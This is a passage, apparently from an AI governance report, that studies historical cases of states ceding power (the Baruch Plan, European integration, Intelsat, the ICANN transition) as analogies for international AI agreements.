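Researchers on AI governance are interested in the Baruch Plan because influential people in a state with a monopoly on a dangerous technology seriously considered giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a frightening new technology can make radical proposals respectable for a time, and that even pragmatic officials may support them. But such support can disappear quickly, as Truman's did.

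*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, although they differ on what went wrong. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals would reject an AI agreement that looked similar. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Better terms for the weaker side might overcome fears of dominance, but a government that will not accept any outside authority would refuse those terms too.

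Some writers conclude that AI governance should be less ambitious. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The most common model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body that governments created in 1957. It inspects nuclear sites but does not own them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an equivalent for AI (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Other writers have reconsidered an international monopoly, partly because other kinds of agreement may not work for advanced AI. Lack of precedent is another reason. Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons in the 1990s, but *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready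 substitute.

Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, while a nuclear weapon has one use. Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments controlled the early atomic programs. AI also has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which showed everyone the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the analogy can still be useful. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, and it is also useful to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

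The differences matter most for the problem of who moves first. AI depends on advanced chips, which inspectors could count, and one work in Hatz's review argues that checks on chips could make verification manageable. But a trained model is a file that people can copy. Unlike inspectors who watch a government dismantle a bomb, inspectors who watch a company delete a model also need to know that nobody kept a copy.

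Rivals in AI might also find it harder than nuclear rivals did to reach a point where both are willing to stop. Once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, extra warheads add little to its security. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop being worth having. If they are right, a company or government that catches up with its rival may still want to get ahead.

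## European states hand powers to common bodies, 1950 to 2020

The atomic talks failed partly because each side feared the other would stop halfway. In 1950 France proposed to put another war industry, coal and steel, under a common authority, and six governments agreed. Their task was easier because no member had to hand over weapons and all took on much the same duties at the same time. Over the following decades Western European states also gave common bodies power over trade, law and money. They did not give up their armies, although they came close in 1954.

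### Two countries with little to lose

The Ruhr, a coal and steel region in western Germany, had long supplied the country's arms industry. From 1949 an International Authority for the Ruhr controlled its production and exports, which gave France special access to the coal and steel it needed to rebuild, according to CVCE, a research center on European integration.

By the spring of 1950 France expected to lose this advantage. Jean Monnet, the head of its planning office, explained why in a discussion paper of May 3. West Germany wanted to raise its steel output from 11 to 14 million tons. Monnet predicted that France would refuse, the Americans would insist, and France would eventually give in, although its steelmakers could not match German prices. Dean Acheson, by then the US secretary of state, sent the same forecast to Washington in his *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on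 the Schuman Plan* (1950), so American officials knew how weak the French thought their position was.

Monnet proposed that the two countries share control instead. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced the plan on May 9, the day before the Allies met in London to discuss German production. Schuman had not known what position to take there, according to a European Parliament history of Monnet's role. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, heard of the plan only that morning or the day before. The planners deliberately kept coal and steel producers out of the drafting, CVCE notes, so the companies could not object in advance.

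In the Schuman Declaration, France offered to place all French and German coal and steel production under a High Authority whose decisions would bind both countries. This was supposed to make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Other European countries could join, and Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg did.

France gained a lasting say over German heavy industry and access to German coal on equal terms, while West Germany got rid of foreign controls. In May 1951 a British Foreign Office paper recommended that the Ruhr authority and the limits on German steel end soon after the new coal and steel treaty took effect. West Germany was therefore giving up powers it did not yet fully have, and France was trading a privilege it expected to lose. Britain, which had full control of its coal and steel, refused to join because it would not accept the limit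 on its sovereignty.

### What the High Authority could do

Under the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), the High Authority had nine members. Governments chose eight of them, and those eight elected the ninth. The nine decided by majority, could not take instructions from any government, and could not hold a financial interest in the coal or steel industry.

The decisions of the European Coal and Steel Community's High Authority bound companies directly, and national authorities had to enforce its fines. The High Authority could cap prices, punish price discrimination and forbid cartels. In a slump serious enough to count as a "manifest crisis", it could set production quotas, but only with the consent of a Council of Ministers from the member governments. In a severe shortage, it could divide the available coal and steel among the member states if the ministers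 failed to agree on a plan.

Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had insisted on the Council because they feared French and German dominance. Governments also kept most of their control over trade with the rest of the world, and the treaty did not change who owned the companies. In this respect the High Authority was much weaker than the atomic authority that Lilienthal and his colleagues had designed in 1946, which would have owned the mines and plants. Leaving ownership alone made the coal and steel plan easier to accept, but it also made evasion easier.

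The treaty had no withdrawal clause, and any general amendment needed ratification by every member. It was to last for fifty years.

### Fifty years of rules that governments often ignored

Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, compared these powers with what happened and found that governments regularly ignored the rules. France went on controlling its domestic steel prices, and Italy kept its exemptions beyond the five years it had negotiated. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that companies were widely disregarding its rules on published prices. It then tried to allow deviations of up to 2.5 percent, but French and Italian producers sued, and the community's Court of Justice ruled the change illegal. Alter and Steinberg remark that the High Authority was the only party really held to the rules.

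In 1959, when Europe had too much coal, the High Authority asked the ministers to declare a manifest crisis. The three smallest members wanted the Authority's help, but Germany, France and Italy refused because they preferred to manage the problem themselves.

The ministers finally declared such a crisis in 1981, for steel, and the Commission, which had absorbed the High Authority, imposed quotas on about 80 percent of steel products. By then governments had spent years on expensive rescues that failed, and politicians were happy to let unelected officials take the blame for plant closures. Alter and Steinberg add that the treaty's expiry date reassured governments that the Commission would not keep its extraordinary powers. This sunset clause may have made it easier to hand over power, but the date was still 21 years away, and the failed rescues and the wish to avoid blame may have been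 enough without it.

The treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) expired on July 23, 2002, with little resistance. The Commission had announced in 1991 that it would let the treaty lapse, and governments were tired of subsidizing steel. The next day, the ECSC's assets passed to the European Community, the wider organization that had developed alongside it, to pay for coal and steel research (Pappalardo, *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty*). Expiry is one of several ways in which the 218 international organizations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts as dead have ended.

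The sunset clause closed the institution on schedule, but the states did not get their old powers back. In a decision of July 2002, their representatives noted that the European Community's treaty would now cover coal and steel.

### France rejects a European army

The Korean War began in June 1950, and the United States wanted West Germany to rearm against the Soviet Union. In October the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army that would include German soldiers, so that West Germany would not have its own army. The six coal and steel states signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952.

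On August 30, 1954, the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to postpone debate on ratifying the European Defence Community (EDC) treaty, which killed it. Four of the other five signatories had already ratified the treaty, and Italy was ready to, according to Deschamps (1997), in *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty*.

The historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol gives three reasons why the French changed their minds. The danger seemed smaller, because Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended in 1953. The 1951 election had strengthened the Gaullists and Communists, who opposed the plan. And the treaty had become less favorable to France during the negotiations. Pleven's version had discriminated against Germany, but the Germans had won their own defense ministry and replaced the planned single commissioner, who would probably have been French, with a group.

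Deschamps adds that American pressure irritated French deputies, and that France was losing a war in Indochina, which made nationalists more protective of the army. Edouard Herriot, a veteran politician, told the Assembly that the defense community "would mean the end of France", according to *Final Vote*, a press report in Papers Past.

The army plan would have restrained France as well as Germany, so France had more to lose from it than from the 1950 coal and steel plan, which had mostly restrained Germany. Time's *Agony of Decision* (1954) reported that the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, then sought a treaty that would limit German arms without restricting French sovereignty. In 1955 West Germany began to rearm as a member of NATO. Mourlon-Druol points out that it gained much more this way than it would have under the army treaty that France had rejected.

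The vote matters for the selection problem because France, one of the same countries, refused to share a power less than four years after it had signed the coal and steel treaty. Its reasons for sharing control of steel did not extend to every other power.

### Losing the veto, and losing the last word

The six governments turned back to economics and in 1957 signed the Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community, a customs union with common policies on trade and farming. They gave its Commission weaker powers than the High Authority had on paper. The Commission could take a government that broke the treaty to the Court of Justice, but could not fine it.

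The treaty also provided for ministers to decide more questions by majority vote from 1966. Countries would have lost their veto on these questions, and the French president, Charles de Gaulle, would not accept that. In 1965 he withdrew his ministers from Council meetings. Under the Luxembourg compromise of January 1966, the French insisted that when a country's very important interests were at stake, discussion should continue until everyone agreed. For the next two decades governments seldom outvoted each other.

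European governments returned to majority voting in the Single European Act of 1986. They wanted a common market without hidden trade barriers, which required hundreds of laws, and under unanimity any one of the twelve governments could have blocked them. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, agreed even though she distrusted common institutions. She gave up Britain's veto on many market rules in return for other countries giving up theirs. Taxation and treaty changes still required unanimity.

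Community law gained supremacy over national law with much less debate. In 1964 an Italian lawyer, Flaminio Costa, refused to pay a small electricity bill because he objected to the nationalization of the industry. The case, Costa v ENEL, reached the Court of Justice, which ruled that Community law must prevail over a conflicting national law, even one passed later. The Treaty of Rome contained no such rule, but the judges argued that the Community could not work if each parliament could override common rules by passing its own laws.

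The Court had no police, so it relied on national judges to enforce its ruling. They could, and sometimes had to, refer questions of Community law to the Court and then apply its answers in their own courts. A government that wanted to disobey a ruling now had to defy its own courts. The referral procedure came from the coal and steel treaty, as Alter and Steinberg note, so that treaty had a larger legacy than its steel policy would suggest. Most national courts came to accept that Community law overrides ordinary national laws, although several kept the right to protect their constitutions.

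The governments had agreed to a court, but they gave up more power than they had knowingly agreed to. They could have overturned its ruling by amending the treaty, but every government had to agree to an amendment.

### Why Germany gave up the mark

By the late 1980s the German central bank, the Bundesbank, largely set interest rates for Western Europe. Most Community members had tied their currencies to each other in 1979, in the European Monetary System, and the German mark was the strongest. If the Bundesbank raised rates, the other central banks usually had to follow or risk a devaluation. France still had its own currency but little freedom to set its own interest rates, and a common central bank would at least give it a vote on them.

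Germany's decision is harder to explain, because it gave up a power that it still had and that reached beyond its borders. A single currency would protect its exporters from devaluations in competing countries, and from rises in the mark whenever investors fled weaker currencies. But the Bundesbank was skeptical, and many German voters saw the mark as their safeguard against inflation.

In June 1988, more than a year before the Berlin Wall fell, the European Community's leaders asked a committee under Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, to plan a monetary union. Chancellor Helmut Kohl of West Germany had been reluctant to commit to a date for treaty negotiations, but he agreed to one in December 1989, a month after the Wall fell. Reunification probably made it harder for him to delay or back out. The timing supports only part of the common view that he traded the mark for French consent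 to German reunification, because the project was already under way.

Kohl obtained strict terms in the Maastricht Treaty, which the governments signed in February 1992:

- The European Central Bank would put stable prices first, as the Bundesbank did, and no government could give it instructions. In October 1993 the governments chose Frankfurt, the Bundesbank's home city, as its seat.
- Countries had to qualify for entry. They needed low inflation and long-term interest rates, a stable exchange rate, an annual budget deficit of no more than 3 percent of national income, and public debt below 60 percent or falling fast enough toward it.
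- Neither the Community nor its members would be liable for another government's debts, and central banks could not lend to governments directly.

Eleven countries adopted the euro in 1999. The Bundesbank survived, but its president now had one vote on the European Central Bank's council, the same as the governor from Luxembourg. Of the institutions in this history, the Bundesbank comes closest to being an incumbent that became obsolete. As with the American bureau that Benson abolished, the government above it made the decision.

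Not all of the terms lasted. Italy and Belgium joined with debts of more than 100 percent of national income. In 2003 France and Germany exceeded the deficit limit, and the finance ministers suspended the procedure against them. From 2010 governments lent Greece and other members large sums to prevent a default. The Court of Justice later accepted these conditional loans as compatible with the treaty, but many Germans had expected the no-bailout rule to prevent any such rescue. The central bank's independence was more durable. Changing it would require a new treaty and every member's consent, while a majority of ministers could decide not to punish a deficit.

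### Does each transfer create pressure for the next?

In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the political scientist Ernst Haas argued that companies, unions and officials who benefit from a common body will begin to look to it rather than to their own governments, and will ask it to do more. He also argued that integrating one industry exposes problems that governments can solve only by integrating another. In his account, integration can continue even if governments don't want a federation, as long as they find each further step easier than living with a half-finished arrangement.

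The coal and steel record counts against this theory. Alter and Steinberg found no lasting shift of loyalty toward the common body, even after the heavy intervention of the 1980s. When steel went into recession again in the early 1990s, struggling firms again asked for help, but governments refused to give the Commission the power to provide it. The rejection of the European army also counts against the theory, because it came so soon after the coal and steel community was created.

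Haas's theory better explains the law and the euro. Once national courts began sending cases to the Court of Justice, private litigants had a reason to bring more of them, and the rulings extended the Court's reach without a new treaty. The Italian economist Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, who helped draft the Delors committee's report, made a similar point about money. Free trade, free movement of capital and fixed exchange rates cannot all coexist with independent national monetary policies, because investors move their money to wherever interest rates are higher. The Community had free trade, was adopting free movement of capital and valued fixed exchange rates, so its members had to give up independent monetary policies.

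But governments under this pressure could instead have let their currencies float, though this had drawbacks. Britain floated the pound in 1992, when it could no longer defend its exchange rate, and stayed in the single market without adopting the euro. Sweden also let its currency float, and it kept the krona after joining the Union in 1995.

### Did states give up powers to save themselves?

The historian Alan Milward argued in *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* that Western European states lost their citizens' confidence through defeat and occupation, and won it back after 1945 with jobs, welfare and support for farmers. In his account, they shared some powers because providing these required foreign markets and common policies. On this view, a government that cedes a power may end up stronger, since voters judge it by what it delivers rather than by how many decisions it makes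 alone.

The history of coal fits Milward's theory well. The European Parliament's summary of *The European Rescue of the Nation State* describes how the common institutions softened the social effects of mine closures in Belgium. Governments used the community when it helped their own industries and ignored it when it did not, as Milward would expect. His theory can also explain the failure of the European army, which would have required France to give up a central function of the state and offered voters little in return.

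The euro is harder to explain with Milward's theory that European states gave up powers to rescue themselves. Members lost the ability to devalue or cut interest rates in a recession, which a government might need to do to protect jobs. The theory still works for France, because the Bundesbank had already taken most of that freedom away. It works less well for Germany, which did not need rescuing.

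Perry Anderson objects more broadly, in the London Review of Books, that a customs union would have been enough if states had only wanted prosperity. They would not have needed a court that could strike down national laws or a commission with executive powers. He attributes these features to Monnet and his circle, who wanted a federation and drafted many of the details. He also thinks Milward understates the role of strategy. In his account, France wanted above all to bind Germany, and had wanted this well before there was any agreement in Paris about the economic benefits.

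### Were the common bodies a way of locking in a bargain?

In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argues that governments start from the economic interests of their main producers. They then bargain, and those that need an agreement least get the most from it. Finally, they give powers to common institutions because they do not trust one another to keep the bargain. A court or an independent central bank makes their promises credible because no government can easily change the outcome later. Each government accepts a loss of control in return for a similar loss by the others.

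The terms of the euro are good evidence for the argument from producers' interests. Germany could live with the existing system more easily than France could, and it got a central bank modelled on its own. The single market also fits, since each government gave up its veto to remove everyone else's. Economic interests can explain why German exporters accepted the euro, but they explain less well why Kohl pushed so hard for it. He defended the single currency as a guarantee of peace and took a political risk for it.

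In coal and steel, governments bargained much as Moravcsik describes, but the High Authority did not lock in the result, because it could not use its considerable powers against a large member. The European army is hard to treat as an economic bargain, and Moravcsik's theory was not designed mainly for defense. The theory still suggests why sharing an army is so difficult. A government can compensate its farmers for a bad trade deal, but it would struggle to compensate a country for losing control of its defense.

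Milward and Moravcsik seem to explain better than Haas why governments agreed to transfer powers. Haas is more useful for understanding what happened afterward, especially in the courts, where those powers grew without much further consent from governments.

### American protection and the memory of war

All three explanations assume some unusual conditions. American troops were stationed in West Germany, and from 1949 NATO committed the United States to defending most of Western Europe. France could therefore let German industry recover without relying on its own army to contain a stronger Germany. In the atomic talks, by contrast, no outside power could protect both the United States and the Soviet Union if the agreement failed.

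The American guarantee made the coal and steel plan safer, but it also made a European army less necessary, since France could reject the army treaty in 1954 and still have American protection. The Treaty of Rome came partly from a loss of trust in Washington. In November 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt to regain the Suez Canal, and American financial pressure forced Britain to stop. Anderson recounts that Adenauer was in Paris for talks on the common market when the British prime minister telephoned with the news. The French cabinet concluded that France needed Europe as a counterweight to the United States, and the same argument later helped get the Treaty of Rome through the National Assembly.

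The memory of war also led people both to support and to oppose sharing powers, and both sides appealed to it in the debate over a European army. It had persuaded Schuman to bind Germany's heavy industry to France's, but many French deputies concluded from it that no German should be in uniform again.

### Can a state take its powers back?

No member state dissolved itself. Each kept its parliament, army, police and most of its taxes, and still appointed the ministers who sat in the Council. If anything became obsolete, it was a state's ability to make certain decisions alone.

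| Power | What members ceded | What they kept | How one member could recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and steel | Binding decisions on prices, cartels and, in a crisis, output | Ownership, most trade policy, the Council's consent to quotas | No exit clause in the treaty, and the powers passed to the Community in 2002 |
| Market rules | The veto on most single-market laws | The veto on taxation and treaty changes | Leave the Union |
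| Legal supremacy | The last word when national and common law conflict | The courts and officials who carry out the rulings | Leave the Union, or defy the Court |
| Money | Interest rates and the currency | Taxes and spending, within deficit limits | No procedure for leaving the euro alone |

In October 1993, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a challenge to the Maastricht Treaty brought by several citizens. It allowed ratification, but described the member states as "masters of the treaties" and said that Germany, though it had joined for an unlimited period, could still end its membership by a later act of its own. The court also said that it would check whether European institutions stayed within the powers Germany had given them. In May 2020, the court refused for the first time to follow a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about the European Central Bank's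 bond purchases. The bank then gave a fuller justification, the German parliament accepted it, and the purchases continued.

The treaties contained no right to leave when the German judges ruled in 1993. The Treaty of Lisbon, which took effect in 2009, added one. Under Article 50, a member that wants to leave notifies the others. Its membership ends two years later even without an agreement, unless all of them extend the deadline.

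In June 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union by 51.9 percent to 48.1 percent. The government gave notice in March 2017, obtained three extensions and left on January 31, 2020. No one used force to stop Britain or disputed its right to leave. The British parliament regained control of trade, farming and migration policy, and the Court of Justice lost most of its authority in the country. Much of the power Britain had handed over therefore counts as lent under Hawkins and colleagues' test, because Britain could take it back.

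Britain took back powers by leaving the European Union, but its official forecaster estimated that this would reduce long-run productivity by about 4 percent. Northern Ireland had to keep many European rules on goods, because checks at its land border with Ireland might have endangered the peace settlement there. Britain was still better placed to leave than most members, because it had kept its own currency and central bank.

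In July 2015 Greek voters rejected the terms of a new rescue loan by 61 to 39 percent. The banks were already closed, and refusing the loan would probably have meant creating a new currency in the middle of a financial collapse. Within about a week the Greek government accepted conditions at least as harsh, and Greece kept the euro.

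## The United States gives up control of a satellite network and of Internet naming, 1964 to 2016

In 1964, the United States was the only country that had launched communications satellites. It still invited other countries to own part of a global satellite network and promised to renegotiate its own leading role within a few years. It was in a much stronger position than France and West Germany had been when they agreed to share control of coal and steel, since neither of them was sure of keeping that control. In 2016, the United States gave up its formal authority over the Internet's system of names. In both cases it kept many of its practical advantages.

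### A private company with a public mission

The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, but the United States led in satellites that relay telephone calls and television. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes Intelsat as a template for an AI project, gives three reasons why President Kennedy wanted a global system. It offered a quick success in the space race, it offered influence in developing countries, and it would prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose planned network would have served mainly rich countries.

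In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company. Telephone and telegraph companies could hold half of its shares and the general public the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Several senators had tried to block the law because they wanted the government to own the system and lease circuits to other countries. In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985), Washburn, who later led the American negotiators, said that the decision to share the technology dated from this fight. The United States had therefore committed itself to having partners before it consulted any, but it had not committed to how much power they would have.

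### Why a temporary deal suited both sides

American officials knew that their lead would shrink. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) predicted that American bargaining power might be "at its peak during the early years of the system". It also predicted that European governments would ask for assurances about the permanent organization in return for letting Comsat manage the network at first.

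The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. Their main strength was that they negotiated together, but Comsat wanted to deal with each country separately. In March 1964 the State Department's *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reported that the company might now realize separate talks were impossible.

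The resulting treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), opened for signature on August 20, 1964. It set up the organization that became known as Intelsat. Each member paid a fixed share of the cost of the satellites and had the same share of the votes. Comsat had 61 percent, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. New members would dilute everyone's share, but the treaty limited this so that Comsat would keep just over half.

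Comsat could therefore block any decision, but it could not make every decision alone. For 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellites, it needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote, which it could not get without at least one European member. For some urgent decisions, this requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan, which the United States had insisted on including, together had exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions.

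They accepted this partly because the arrangement was supposed to be temporary. Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. The governments would aim to have a new treaty in force by January 1970. The treaty had to protect existing investments and give every member a chance to influence general policy.

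The Europeans could accept a weak position for a few years if they could then bargain again from a stronger one, while the United States cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. It wanted satellites in a high orbit that keeps them above one point on the equator, because these work with ground stations cheap enough for developing countries.

The 1964 treaty had no expiry date, although Forethought has called this arrangement time-bound. It stayed in force until a new treaty replaced it, so if the talks had failed, Comsat would have kept its majority and its job as manager. The coal and steel treaty, by contrast, would end after fifty years unless governments extended it.

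The other members had more than the date to protect them. They could leave with three months' notice, and a global network needed ground stations on their territory. In time the Europeans might also be able to build their own satellites.

### Comsat loses its veto

The United States began with a modest offer. In October 1967 it proposed that Comsat continue as manager "at least for the present" and that an assembly of all members have little importance, according to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American briefing paper. When the conference opened in Washington in February 1969, the first head of the American delegation thought one meeting would be enough.

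The negotiations took 27 months. Intelsat had 69 members by then, and many of them wanted a truly international organization. Japan and Australia put together a compromise in 1970, and the conference approved a final text in May 1971. The new treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), took effect on February 12, 1973.

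| | Interim treaty, 1964 | Permanent treaty, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Comsat's votes | 61 percent at first, and always more than half | In line with its use of the network, up to 40 percent |
| Could Comsat pass a decision alone? | Yes, except on the 14 important matters | No, it needed at least three other board members on matters of substance |
| Could it block one alone? | Yes | No, because all but three of the board members could outvote it |
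| Who managed the network? | Comsat | Comsat until early 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Was there an assembly with equal votes? | No | Yes, with one vote for each country |

The board had about twenty members. Decisions normally needed two-thirds of the votes, which the other members could not reach without Comsat's 40 percent. But a proposal could also pass if all but three members supported it, regardless of their combined share of the votes. Comsat now needed three allies to be sure of blocking a proposal.

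The government agreed to these terms, and Comsat bore most of the loss. Its representatives sat on the American delegation and fought hard for its position. Washburn thought Comsat's managers gave way because they saw the change as inevitable. Countries were joining quickly, and other members' use of the network was growing faster than America's. The chairman seemed less willing to accept the outcome and, in Washburn's view, took it as "some kind of a personal defeat". Washburn had negotiated the treaty and had reason to remember it as a success, but the fall in Comsat's share to about 52 percent by 1972 is consistent with his account.

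Comsat also got reasonable exit terms. It kept its investment and received a contract to manage the network for six more years. After that, Intelsat's director general had to contract out technical work "to the maximum extent practicable", so Comsat could hope to keep some of it.

The government had wider interests than Comsat did. It had presented Intelsat to developing countries as a shared project, and insisting on permanent American control would have damaged that image. NASA officials had also worried since 1966 that Europe would build a competing network. American manufacturers did not need Comsat's votes to win contracts. In the early 1970s Intelsat still spent 92 percent of its money in the United States, because American companies were well ahead of their competitors.

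### The United States keeps the rockets

American willingness to share did not extend to rockets, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can be adapted to carry a nuclear warhead. *NSAM 338* (1965), a directive from President Lyndon Johnson, supported a single global network and allowed officials to withhold space technology. *NSAM 354* (1966) offered to help Europe's rocket program, but not to help with communications satellites outside the shared network, except for some use of an American defense system.

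The new treaty's rules on rival networks were much stricter in practice than on paper. The United States had wanted a single global system, while European governments wanted the right to build a regional one. Under the compromise, countries planning a separate international network had to consult Intelsat's assembly, which would judge whether the network would cause "significant economic harm". After a long argument about sanctions, delegates agreed that the assembly could only make recommendations.

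Europe still needed an American rocket. In January 1971 U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, wrote to Comsat's president. He said in the *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)* that the United States would promise a launch in advance only if two-thirds of the assembly approved the network. He saw "only the remotest possibility" of that majority if the United States said the plan would seriously harm Intelsat. A negative recommendation could therefore work almost like a veto against countries without their own rockets.

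France and West Germany had planned two satellites, called Symphonie, to compete with Intelsat. NASA launched them in 1974 and 1975, but on the condition that nobody used them commercially, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*.

By using its rocket monopoly to protect a satellite network, the United States gave Europe a reason to end that monopoly. According to ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1*, the American terms persuaded European ministers to approve a rocket of their own in July 1973. The company builds Ariane rockets and tells the story as one of European resolve, but European governments also wanted to close a wider technological gap with the United States. Intelsat itself placed its first Ariane order in 1977, according to Via Satellite (2026). By the 1990s Ariane had won most of the world's commercial launches.

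The weak rules on rival networks later helped the United States as well. By 1985 its communications regulator had approved private American satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat. Washburn pointed out that the government could let them go ahead even if the other members objected, because the treaty contained no sanctions.

### Intelsat becomes a company

Regional satellites took some of Intelsat's business in the 1980s, and fiber-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic in the 1990s. Intelsat had to charge all customers the same rate for the same service, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it also had to cut them in poor countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more.

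The United States had less interest in winning over developing countries after the Cold War, and in 2000 Congress passed a law to press for privatization. Intelsat's members turned the network into a private company in 2001. A small intergovernmental organization remained to protect service to countries that depended on the network. By then satellites were only one of several ways to carry international traffic, so governments gave up much less than they would have in 1973.

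### Who edits the Internet's root zone?

Computers on the Internet find each other by numerical addresses, and the domain name system translates names such as example.org into those numbers. A small file called the root zone, at the top of this system, lists every top-level domain, such as .org or .uk, and the servers that hold each domain's records. If someone deleted the entry for a country's domain, websites and email addresses under that domain would stop working for most people as stored copies of the records expired.

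The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, or IANA, is the name for a set of mostly clerical tasks: processing changes to the root zone, giving blocks of numerical addresses to regional registries, and keeping lists of the codes that Internet software uses. For years the computer scientist Jon Postel and his colleagues at the University of Southern California did this work under contracts with the US government.

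In 1998 the Commerce Department decided to hand coordination of the system to the private sector. A new nonprofit corporation in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), took on the work. The department said it wanted to end its role by September 30, 2000, but it kept that role until 2016.

The Commerce Department hired ICANN under a contract that cost the government nothing, and kept renewing it. Operators of top-level domains had to send changes to ICANN. The department then checked that ICANN had followed the proper procedures, and Verisign, an American company, edited the root zone file. In 2005 the government announced that it would keep its role in authorizing changes.

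Intelsat's deadline also slipped, but only by three years. The 1964 treaty obliged the United States to call a conference, and the other members had votes, money and ground stations to bargain with. The deadline for Internet naming was only a statement of American policy, and no other government had a contractual right to enforce it.

Pressure grew in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance. The surveillance damaged trust in the United States as a guardian of the Internet, although it did not depend on the root zone. That October the heads of ICANN and several other technical organizations called for a faster move to global control. Some governments had long wanted a United Nations agency to take over, and American officials feared that keeping the contract would strengthen that campaign.

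### A contract that ended when nobody renewed it

On March 14, 2014, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to give up its role. It asked ICANN to bring together companies, engineers, governments and Internet users to design a replacement. The plan needed broad support and had to keep the system secure, reliable and open. The department also said it would reject any plan that replaced it with governments or an intergovernmental organization, so China and Russia could not take over the American role, either directly or through a UN agency.

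The contract had given the department some power over ICANN, because the department could have hired someone else. To replace this check, the new plan gave groups representing address registries, domain operators, businesses, users and governments the power to reject ICANN's budgets and remove its directors. An independent panel could issue binding rulings when ICANN broke its own rules. ICANN also moved the IANA work to a separate affiliate, so that the work could go elsewhere if the affiliate performed badly. Governments kept a mainly advisory role, and ICANN's board could reject their joint advice if 60 percent of its directors agreed.

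Many Republicans in Congress thought the plan would make it easier for authoritarian governments to censor the Internet. From December 2014, Congress barred the department from spending money on giving up its role. The House of Representatives voted 378 to 25 for a bill that would have given Congress time to review the plan, but the Senate did not pass it. In September 2016, Senator Ted Cruz led a campaign to continue the spending ban, but congressional leaders left the ban out of a temporary budget law. Four states then sued, and a federal judge refused to intervene. The contract expired at the end of September 30, 2016.

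The contract would end unless the department renewed it, so the opponents had the difficult task of getting a new law or a court order to stop that. In the Intelsat talks, by contrast, doing nothing would have left Comsat in charge.

### What the United States still controlled

The end of the contract had little effect on American jurisdiction. ICANN is still a California corporation, subject to American courts and sanctions law. An American appeals court had already decided whether victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran could seize its .ir domain through ICANN. The court ruled against them in August 2016, largely because a seizure would harm other people who relied on the system.

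Verisign continued to edit the root zone, now under a contract with ICANN, and to run .com under a separate agreement with the Commerce Department. Twelve organizations operate the main servers that distribute the root zone. Nine of them are American, including three parts of the federal government.

The authority that the department gave up was also limited, because the root zone works only if server operators and Internet providers choose to use it. In January 1998 Postel asked some of the operators to copy the root zone file from his computer instead of the official one. Eight did so, until government officials told him to stop. If the United States had deleted a rival's domain, other countries could have restored the entry in their own copies of the file and used those. The department apparently never tried to remove a country's domain.

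When the United States gave up control of Internet naming, the main thing it lost may have been a power it could have used only once, and perhaps unsuccessfully. In return, it no longer had to defend this power to other governments. On February 28, 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains from the root zone, and ICANN refused two days later. Under the old contract, the US government would probably have come under pressure to act.

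Intelsat is better evidence that a leading country will accept a real loss. Comsat lost a veto that it had used to protect its position, and in 1971 nobody could be sure that cables would later make satellites less important. But controlling the network would not have let the United States dominate its rivals, because the network carried commercial traffic and armed forces built separate systems for their most sensitive communications. The United States tried to keep control of rockets, which were more dangerous to share. The Baruch Plan would have required it to give up its atomic weapons.

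The United States could also work around what it had given up fairly easily. It could not recover its old voting share in Intelsat unless other members agreed, but it licensed competitors in the 1980s. Congress can still pass laws that bind ICANN, because it is a California corporation, although using them to seize the root zone might lead other countries to set up root zones of their own.

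## A parliament and a regulator that backed their own abolition, 1976 to 1985

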